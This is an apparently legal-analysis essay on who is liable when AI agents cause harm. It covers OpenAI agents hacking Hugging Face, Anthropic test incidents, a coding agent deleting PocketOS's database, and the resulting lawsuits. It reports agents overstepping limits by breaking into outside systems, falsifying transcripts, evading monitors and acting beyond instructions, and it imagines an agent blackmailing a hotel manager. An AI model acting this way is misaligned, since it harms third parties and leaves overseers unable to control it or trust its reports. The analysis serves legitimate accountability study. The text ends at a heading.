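OpenAI's agents got past barriers that they had every reason to recognise as such. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then treated a fellow agent's "GO" on the message board as permission. Others refused to join in. METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The equivalent in the cloud storage example is an agent that edits the "do not delete" label and then misreports what it deleted.

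Anthropic's July account is closer to the version in which someone at the retailer had mislabelled the drawings years before. Anthropic had given the models reason to think they were attacking a practice target. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents.

The contrast is weaker than it looked in July, though it has not disappeared. Anthropic supplied the false belief, but Mythos 5 kept it despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case that a faulty connection cannot explain. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

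If a property owner sends a demolition crew to the wrong address, most people will blame the owner. They will also blame the crew if it ignored family photographs on the walls. With an AI agent, the same company can be responsible for both kinds of fault. Anthropic wrote the prompt and also trained the model that ignored evidence of the mistake. Irregular may share the blame for the connection, but it did not train Claude. Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which describes its engineering practice and does not admit liability.

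### Loss of control or corporate misbehaviour

In its 21 September brief on the Hugging Face incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents met all three of Bengio's conditions for this. Their goal was misaligned, since they were trying to fool the scorer. They were capable of pursuing it, since they could find previously unknown software flaws. Their environment, a poorly monitored network with a shared package store, allowed it. Anthropic's models needed much less capability because their route to the internet was already open, and they got in through ordinary weaknesses such as bad passwords.

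The brief gives no probability for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. In the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It treats this as a more serious concern than neglected security. The METR findings support the claims about rule-breaking and concealment. It is less clear whether people had lost the ability to stop the agents. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to a particular run on 27 June and let it continue, but the repairs made in early July failed within about a day of the tests restarting, so control was hardly reliable.

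Tucker and colleagues argue that by making this incident its first case study, the panel assumed that something peculiar to AI agents had gone wrong. They think it could have been an ordinary failure of secure design that happened to involve agents. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the package store), which leave out the people who built and ran the system. They also think that liability for corporate misbehaviour is enough reason to act, without appealing to disputed forecasts of catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* had made a similar complaint in July about the panel's general definition of AI, which doesn't mention people.

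Tucker and colleagues also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as if it revealed a humanlike mind. Anthropic's reversal gives this warning some support. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

Their claim that the system did exactly what its makers built it to do is harder to accept. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer Claude models did so in about 30%. If the setting alone explained this behavior, the models should have behaved alike. Their training must account for much of the difference. A company also chose that training, so accepting that a model is misaligned does not excuse its developer.

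How the incidents are described still affects who is held responsible. Describing them as agents escaping makes it easier for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that the agents' own decisions caused it. Describing them as misconfigured tests shifts attention to whoever set up the network, which in Anthropic's case includes Irregular. Describing them as corporate conduct shifts attention to human decisions, such as running hacking tests without the available monitoring, letting the June run continue and restarting in July. A claimant suing OpenAI for negligence could rely on those decisions without proving anything about what the agents wanted or believed.

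Even then, parties other than OpenAI could also be held responsible. The package store and Hugging Face's systems both had unknown flaws, and some users had left their login details publicly visible. Under proportionate liability, OpenAI could argue for a smaller share by pointing to these other parties. That might reduce what a victim recovers, but it seems unlikely to leave the victim with no claim, given how much OpenAI has admitted.

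A person who knowingly did what these agents did to Hugging Face could expect to be criminally prosecuted for computer intrusion. Such offences generally require intent, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack another company. Someone there may well deserve blame for carelessness, but there may be nobody to convict of the intrusion itself.

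## Early court cases over what agents and chatbots did

A civil court can order a company to pay, or to change how it works, without convicting anyone of a crime. By December 2026, a non-profit group and the state of California had each filed a civil suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. No ruling in either suit had been reported in the press by early December, so the claims about OpenAI's conduct are still allegations except where the company has admitted them. An older and much smaller dispute did end in a decision.

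### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

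Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims, and asked for about 880 Canadian dollars. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that lose money for someone who reasonably relies on them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found for Moffatt and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

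The case is famous for Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one page against another. "Separate legal entity" was the tribunal's interpretation of an argument that Air Canada barely explained, so the airline may not have meant to make that claim.

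Moffatt had a very easy case to make. The airline ran the chatbot, the false statement was about the airline's own prices, and the victim was a paying customer who had relied on it. No other company's conduct was at issue. The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. It is still useful evidence on premise 4 of the argument for wider gaps, because the chatbot could not answer for its mistake and the tribunal needed only to look at who had deployed it.

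### PocketOS

The later disputes mostly involve agents that take actions, as opposed to chatbots that give bad information. (Amazon's suit against Perplexity over a shopping agent is one of these, though it is mainly about whose permission such an agent needs.)

A case from late April 2026 closely resembles that of the furniture supplier's missing drawings. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used to test changes away from live data. The agent had a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it without being asked. In an unrelated file, it found a token, which works like a password, for PocketOS's cloud provider. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database,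 and the backups were lost too. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

When somebody asked what had happened, the agent wrote a confession that listed the rules it had broken. Some headlines emphasized the confession, but Anthropic's own retreat from reading beliefs into Claude's written reasoning is a reason to be cautious about it. PocketOS's setup matters more for liability. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules, had left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it, and used a cloud platform that did not require a second confirmation. Brinsa concludes that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access.

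Brinsa mentions no claim by PocketOS against Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider. If PocketOS made one, its contracts with them would probably matter more than the law of negligence, since software suppliers commonly limit their liability to business customers. Each supplier could also cite the exposed token in its defence. PocketOS is in a weaker position than the furniture supplier because it was both the victim and the deployer, and chose the agent and its permissions itself.

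PocketOS's customers are in a position closer to the furniture supplier's. A rental firm that lost its bookings did not choose the agent and may never have heard of Cursor, but it would have a contract with PocketOS and could ask why a careful software company kept its backups where one command could delete them. PocketOS might then bear the loss, even though three larger companies had each contributed to it. If PocketOS went bankrupt, the rental firms would face a liability gap unless they could establish a claim against one of the larger companies.

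### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim against OpenAI in July, and it made its demands publicly. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the traces of the agents' actions so that researchers could study them. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences.

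OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July. On 31 July, Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations" (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Novak took him to be hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight the leading AI companies in court. OpenAI later published its technical report and let METR read transcripts, which partly meets the first demand.

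Hugging Face's size has become a less convincing explanation. CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for roughly $13 billion. As an Nvidia subsidiary, Hugging Face can afford lawyers, but it may have commercial reasons not to sue, or it may have settled privately with OpenAI.

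The Next Web suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on how the attack is described. On its account, if a machine escaped on its own, the whole industry has a new problem and needs new tools, but if an engineer set up a sandbox badly, one company made one mistake and "owes an apology rather than a fund". Negligence law would treat the two cases in nearly the opposite way. A claimant would want to prove that the sandbox was badly configured, whereas an escape that no reasonable precaution could have prevented would help the defence. Delangue's description of the event as the first autonomous agent cyberattack may help publicise a defence fund, but a lawyer for Hugging Face would probably have avoided it because it could weaken a negligence claim.

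### Federal and Florida officials

Public officials had started to take an interest by September. On the 25th, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, spoke about "rogue" AI at a Reuters event in Austin. Brinsa reports that Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He claimed that when companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what somebody had told it to do. He thought the FTC could deal with such cases under its existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

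Ferguson's factual claim is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face transcripts. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told the agents to attack another company. But his legal conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. A company can be responsible for a tool that doesn't follow its instructions, just as a carmaker would be responsible for a car with faulty brakes.

Ferguson's record is also narrower than the speech suggests. Brinsa points out that in 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service that people could use to generate fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. An FTC that followed his reasoning would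 more readily challenge OpenAI's public statements about safety than the design of its agents.

In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not allege wrongdoing, so neither company has had an accusation to answer.

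Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went much further. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that on 28 September he asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. This is the most drastic remedy anyone has sought in these disputes, since it would apply to models that have harmed nobody. Development had evidently not stopped seven weeks later, when California's complaint described models that OpenAI "is currently developing".

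In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and sought to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". According to the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Suing an executive personally is one way to address a culpability gap, because it asks a court to find that a particular person behaved badly. Florida would have to prove what Altman knew and did, which it has so far only alleged.

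Other governments have also sued over chatbots. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That claim concerns the failure of OpenAI's staff to act on information they allegedly had, so it would survive even if the chatbot had behaved perfectly.

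### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York-based non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its own rogue systems.

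The agents did not attack LASST, so it needed a law that lets a bystander sue. It chose California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private claimant must have lost money or property, and LASST argues that it did because it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the attack. OpenAI will presumably dispute this. Many organisations spent time on the Hugging Face attack, and a court may hesitate to let them all sue.

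LASST makes two main arguments. First, it argues that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they violated the state's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It points to OpenAI's decision to run the tests without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, and to give the agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Second, it argues that the practices were unfair because OpenAI left outsiders to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz notes that LASST alludes here to a letter in which OpenAI and other companies urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence.

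The anti-hacking argument has to deal with knowledge, because the statute's offences generally require somebody to have acted knowingly. Lotz reports that LASST makes the allegation at two levels. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". (Wilful blindness means suspecting something and taking care not to find out.)

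The transcripts readily support the first allegation, since one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", but a court would have to find a guilty state of mind in something the law treats as an object. The second allegation is legally ordinary but harder to prove. OpenAI's admission that its on-call staff let a suspicious run continue on 27 June is good evidence that somebody knew the agents were escaping, but weaker evidence that anyone knew they would attack another company two weeks later.

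LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The court order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. This wording alone might achieve little, because OpenAI did not discover the July attack until it was over. Under such an order, it could have acted the same way and still maintained that it had not knowingly caused the access. LASST also asks for an order against knowingly using unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could cover running hacking tests without monitoring. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

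OpenAI told CNBC that the incident was serious and that it had acted in response, but that the suit was "completely without merit". The statement does not indicate whether OpenAI will contest LASST's right to sue, the facts, the reading of the statute or all three.

### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the state's suit in the same court on 16 November. As the state's chief law officer, he does not have to show a personal loss. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants, a standard way to let the state add people or companies it later finds were involved.

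California also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, and adds a claim of public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares. Polluting a river is a textbook example. The state has to persuade the court that inadequately supervised hacking tests similarly endanger everyone who uses a networked computer.

The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards, and that this made the attack foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strong monitoring and secure sandboxes, and that it obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

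The allegation about misleading statements may be the easiest to prove, because it does not depend on an agent's goals or on whether anyone could have predicted its behaviour. The court would compare what OpenAI told people about its testing with what it actually did, and OpenAI has conceded that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitoring on the hacking tests. The state would still have to identify particular statements that were likely to deceive people.

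California also claims that the Hugging Face attack was one case among many. It says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the cases in the complaint, which involve the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. In another incident, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its own passwords and keys.

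The figure of 80 comes from the state's description of what OpenAI told it, and OpenAI has not released a list. It does not mean that 80 outside organisations suffered damage. But it suggests that publicity is a poor measure of how often agents cause trouble, and that many of the affected organisations would not have known whom to complain to until OpenAI wrote to them. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has now warned dozens of organisations.

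In its complaint, California dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". But in a passage quoted by Boone, it also accuses OpenAI of developing models that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive their monitors. Tucker and colleagues would probably like the first description and object to the second. I think California is right to use both. It can hold OpenAI responsible for the attack while believing that the models were misaligned, and the misalignment strengthens its case if OpenAI knew about it.

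Bonta wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, disgorgement (giving up profits from the practices) and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the total to $2.5 billion. The penalties would go to public treasuries.

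Pusateri said publicly that the suit seems to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the big labs have found, The Straits Times reports. This may be a fair complaint about enforcement, since Anthropic had incidents of its own. As a defence, it could also hurt OpenAI, because a risk that every lab has identified is hard to present as a surprise.

### Who is asking for compensation

Only one of these disputes has put money in a victim's pocket.

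| Dispute | Who brought it | What the injured party would get | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The customer who lost money | Damages | Customer won in February 2024 |
| Hugging Face's demands | The company that the agents attacked | Computing power, outside court | No public agreement by the end of July |
| Florida's request to halt development | State attorney general | Nothing directly | OpenAI still developing models in November |
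| *LASST v. OpenAI* | Non-profit that diverted resources | Nothing directly | No reported ruling |
| FTC inquiry | Federal regulator | Nothing so far | Subpoenas issued |
| *California v. OpenAI* | State attorney general | Nothing directly | No reported ruling |

LASST and California could win everything they have asked for without Hugging Face recovering any money. But the anti-hacking statute that LASST relies on also allows the owner of a computer system to sue a violator for compensation, and Hugging Face might also be able to sue for negligence. Hugging Face has not publicly pursued a claim, but it has a plausible one against a very rich company, so it probably doesn't face a liability gap.

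Smaller victims are in a worse position. A volunteer-run website that spent a weekend clearing up after an agent might have lost a few thousand dollars, and a person whose birth date an agent copied may not be able to show any financial loss. Neither is likely to sue OpenAI alone. Public enforcement can help because the state can act on many small harms at once and demand documents that a small claimant would struggle to get. If the penalties are large enough, they deter the company, but the small victims still bear their own losses.

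No defendant in these disputes is known to have explicitly pleaded that its AI acted alone. Air Canada came closest, though the tribunal had to reconstruct its argument. OpenAI has said publicly that its models went to Hugging Face of their own accord, but only as a description of the event. Its reported replies to both lawsuits are press statements that do not use the agents' independence as a defence. A recent California statute, AB 316, also bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Commentators who worry about this defence are mostly concerned about a future case.

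These disputes are also an unrepresentative sample, because harms for which nobody can find a defendant do not become lawsuits. In the Hugging Face attack, the same company trained the agents, ran them, kept the logs and eventually confessed, so nobody had to work out which of several firms was responsible. Most businesses that use agents have an arrangement more like that of PocketOS, whose loss involved a model from one company, a coding tool from another and a cloud platform from a third.

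## Whether developers' own warnings make the harm foreseeable

AI developers publish a lot about how their products might go wrong, and California is now using some of it against OpenAI. In the suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade". Claimants could use similar reasoning against almost any company that trains advanced agents:

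1. The developer publicly warns that its models may deceive people, seek access that nobody gave them or get round restrictions.
2. It therefore foresaw conduct of that kind.
3. It therefore owed precautions to the people whom such conduct might hurt.
4. If it left out a reasonable precaution and somebody was hurt as a result, it has to pay.

If this argument from warnings works, the developers who worry most about misalignment will find it hardest to claim that they could not have foreseen the damage. California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so it does not have to prove negligence. A victim seeking compensation often would, and foreseeability matters in two separate ways in a negligence claim.

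### Duty and the limits of liability

One use of foreseeability is to help establish a duty of care. Courts are more willing to hold that a defendant owed someone this duty if it could foresee hurting people in that person's position. A retailer whose agent can delete files in a shared account can easily foresee harming a supplier who keeps drawings there.

But foreseeability is not always enough to create a duty. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI models can damage many interests that criminal law and the intentional torts protect but negligence law does not. A company that loses a week of its engineers' time to an intrusion may have suffered only economic loss, and American courts are often reluctant to recognise a duty to prevent that. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases in which a model behaves much as a serious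 human wrongdoer would. In hacking cases, courts would have to borrow from the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Until a court extends the duty this way, a victim like Hugging Face could prove that OpenAI foresaw the attack and still lose a negligence claim.

There is little precedent on AI. The newsletter fathomai looks for guidance in data breach lawsuits, where companies that hold sensitive data have to take reasonable care to protect it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was not holding Hugging Face's data when its agents took it.

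Foreseeability also limits which harms a careless defendant must pay for. In an example that American lawyers use, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. Running hacking tests without monitoring is careless because the agents might break into other people's computers. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would not be liable for a fire if its agents had stayed in their sandbox but worked a server so hard that it overheated and started one.

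### What OpenAI knew before the attack

California's evidence that OpenAI foresaw the harm varies a lot in strength, and the decade of warnings may be the weakest part. A warning that criminals might use AI for hacking would not show that OpenAI expected its own agents to attack anyone during a test. The complaint also quotes current and former employees who see a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but that is far bigger than a break-in, and former employees do not speak for the company.

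OpenAI's assessments of particular models are more useful to the state. In February 2026 Altman said that a new coding model was the first to be rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying risks (Fortune, 2026). That shows OpenAI knew one of its models could help somebody do serious damage, but it doesn't show that a model would do the damage without being asked.

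The state addresses this gap by alleging that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and can often act destructively or deceptively to complete a task. Knowledge of this behaviour and knowledge of the models' hacking skill are much more damaging together than either is alone, because a skilled hacker that ignores instructions is a foreseeable danger to any computer it can reach.

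Even so, the best evidence of foreseeability is what OpenAI did and saw before the attack, rather than any warnings. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI overlooked signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) likewise traces the state's claim of foreseeability to poor security practices. OpenAI has admitted that its staff saw agents reach the internet well before the attack. Having seen that, the company could have foreseen that its agents might get out again, even without ten years of warnings.

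Some of the material in the complaint came too late to show what OpenAI expected in July. Boone reports that Bonta cites an OpenAI report from early October, which disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both documents would be strong evidence of foresight in a case about an attack in 2027.

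Developers seem to know that claiming surprise is a weak defence. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer, facing a claim over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The defendants argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safety guardrails. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be reckless to argue that the behaviour could not have been predicted or prevented, because a developer that admits releasing a dangerous model it could not control invites punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

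This moves the dispute to the third and fourth steps of the argument, about precautions. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that negligence law does not cover harm from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, since no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be the careless act if the remaining risk is too great. That is right in principle, but jurors would have to weigh a whole technology's benefits against its dangers. The Hugging Face case is much easier, because OpenAI already had monitoring software and had not switched it on for these tests.

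### How specific the foresight must be

Whether OpenAI foresaw the harm depends on how one describes it. All of these descriptions fit the attack:

- An AI system did something harmful.
- A misaligned agent broke rules in order to finish a task.
- Agents in a hacking test got out and broke into another company's computers.
- About 700 agents coordinated through a package store to attack Hugging Face for clues about how a test was scored.

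Everyone foresaw the first and nobody foresaw the last. A defendant will naturally prefer a detailed description and a claimant a vague one.

In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), the legal scholar Anat Lior argues that claimants should be able to rely on the foreseeability of a general class of failure, rather than of the particular failure that harmed them. She separates alignment failures from malfunctions and misuse, and thinks the real difficulty with foreseeability lies in alignment. Experts constantly warn that alignment failures will happen, but it is extremely hard to predict which ones. Lior thinks her approach is fair because AI companies know the problem is inherent in their technology and sell it anyway. She also argues that a narrower test would let companies use the alignment problem to escape liability altogether, which would remove much of their incentive to be careful.

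American law leaves room for developers' own warnings to make a harm foreseeable. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, jurors use their own "judgment and common sense" to decide whether a harm was foreseeable. They do not have to find that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable if the harm came from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against.

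English judges have disagreed for decades about which harms count as foreseeable. In 1963 the House of Lords held the Post Office liable to a boy who was burned after a paraffin lamp fell into an unattended manhole and exploded, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. A year later, the Court of Appeal ruled against a factory worker who was burned when a vat of molten chemicals erupted a minute or two after a lid slipped into it. The judges regarded an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. Both victims were burned by a hot substance that somebody had handled carelessly, and it is not easy to explain why only one of them won damages.

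Lior's version of the general test may be too broad. She mentions the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the earth, and infers that catastrophe is certainly foreseeable. But if a story like that makes a harm foreseeable, it is hard to think of a harm that isn't, and foreseeability no longer limits anything. Something similar has happened in nuisance law, where a California judge in 2024 let school districts pursue social media companies, accepting that the companies could readily foresee the strain that addictive design would place on schools. According to the law firm Debevoise's commentary, *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024), the same argument could apply to any practice that allegedly harmed young people.

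In hindsight, jurors are also more likely to favour the general description, since an event looks more predictable once it has happened. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises them to document risk controls.

The shotgun example suggests a better test than either extreme, which is whether the harm came from what made the defendant's conduct careless. Testing hacking agents on a poorly isolated network without monitoring is careless because they may break into somebody's computers. Hugging Face suffered that harm, so the third description is the right one for this case, and it counts against OpenAI.

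A harder case would be an AI travel agent that cannot get a refund from a hotel and threatens to publish the manager's private messages. Its developer might have foreseen wrong bookings and overspending, and tested for both. On Lior's view, the developer is still liable if it was careless, since blackmail is one more alignment failure. On the narrower test, the hotel manager would have to show that a careful developer would have guarded against threats as well. The answer could change quickly, because a careful developer would test for blackmail once researchers had published a few examples of agents threatening people.

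Few judges have had to choose between these tests for AI agents, partly because most AI-related tort disputes settle before a judge rules, according to Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025), an interview with Lior. In *AI Tort Liability*, the retired judge MacKenzie (2025) is confident that century-old negligence principles can handle autonomous systems. But Anthropic warned in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

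Anthropic's warning describes the law accurately, but it would make a poor defence. A developer can be unsure who would have to pay for a break-in and still know that agents break in. Anthropic had published accounts of three such incidents of its own two months earlier.

### Several parties who all saw it coming

*Acting with AI* accepts Lior's point in part. Foreseeing alignment failures as a class helps to show that somebody owed a duty of care, but it does not help a court divide the fault when several parties contributed to the harm. In the case of the deleted drawings, the software company could foresee that its agent might delete the wrong files, and so could the retailer and the manager who left it running overnight. Even the supplier might have guessed that files in somebody else's account were at risk, so general foresight does not distinguish between the four parties.

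This criticism of the argument from warnings is fair, but it applies less to Lior, who does not rely on foreseeability. She would treat whoever could best monitor and guide the agent as its principal, much like an employer. She would also make joint principals jointly and severally liable, so the supplier could collect everything from the richest of them. The UK drafters think English law does not currently allow vicarious liability for an AI system, and Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties with it in America too.

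A court could also compare what each party could have done to prevent the harm. An article in Lawfare argues that the developer is generally in the best position to do so, since it chooses the training data, model design and safeguards. That argument is persuasive if an agent ignores a "do not delete" label, but less so if it deletes unlabelled files because a manager gave it permission to delete anything. In the second case, the retailer could have prevented the loss in a minute by changing a setting.

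The problem hardly arises for the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI was both developer and deployer. A claim over Anthropic's misconfigured tests would be more complicated, because both Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, could foresee that hacking agents with internet access might hack a third party. A court would need to know who was supposed to check the tests' internet connection.

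### A developer that says nothing

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, train identical models. Alder publishes a report warning that its agents sometimes break out of test environments, while Birch publishes nothing. Both then run the same hacking test without monitoring, and each company's agents break into a hospital's computers and damage its records.

Negligence law uses an objective standard, which mostly prevents a result where Alder is liable because it published a warning and Birch is not because it didn't. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which jurors consider how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. A reasonably careful developer reads what other developers publish, so Alder's report is also evidence against Birch, as are OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and METR's investigation of it.

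California's statute on frontier AI would also make it hard for Birch to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The statute lists cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight among the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for. A break-in at one hospital may not be severe enough to qualify, but it is the same type of conduct.

Something similar has already happened to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) describes how lawyers in the early cases repeatedly told courts that they had not known an AI could invent a case. Since 2024, professional bodies such as the American Bar Association have directed lawyers to understand the limits of these tools before using them, and the excuse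 has lost most of its force, even for lawyers who never published a warning about ChatGPT themselves.

The parallel is weak in one respect, because a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, while Birch has no equally simple way to check that an agent will behave. Since the risk was publicly known, it is easy to say that Birch should have done something, but harder to say what. Isolation and monitoring are obvious candidates for agents in a hacking test, but the right precautions are much less clear for an agent that a million customers use for different jobs.

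Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* goes further and argues that developers' ignorance can itself establish foreseeability. OpenAI has published research on why its models confidently state falsehoods, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that developers have almost no insight into why a model produces a particular output. The article concludes that if Yampolskiy is right, developers cannot call the failures unpredictable. This is sensible if it means that unpredictability is a reason to take more care, as with Königs's engineer, but it does not follow that every particular failure was foreseeable.

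Alder's report proves that it actually knew of the risk, which could support punitive damages if it then did nothing. Birch has published no such report, but its internal emails may show that it knew too, and claimants can usually obtain internal documents once a case gets past its early stages. *Architectural Negligence* credits such documents with winning two cases against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors who saw evidence of disregarded employee warnings found that Meta had misled consumers about safety, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million in penalties. The next day, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design, half of it in punitive damages. A company that knows about a danger and keeps quiet may look worse to a jury than one that published a warning.

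Silence helps Birch most when it alone has discovered a danger and nobody finds the evidence. Foreseeability also depends on when the harm happened. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack made this kind of failure famous. A claimant would find it harder to prove what a careful developer should have expected in January than after that attack.

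### Whether liability punishes candour

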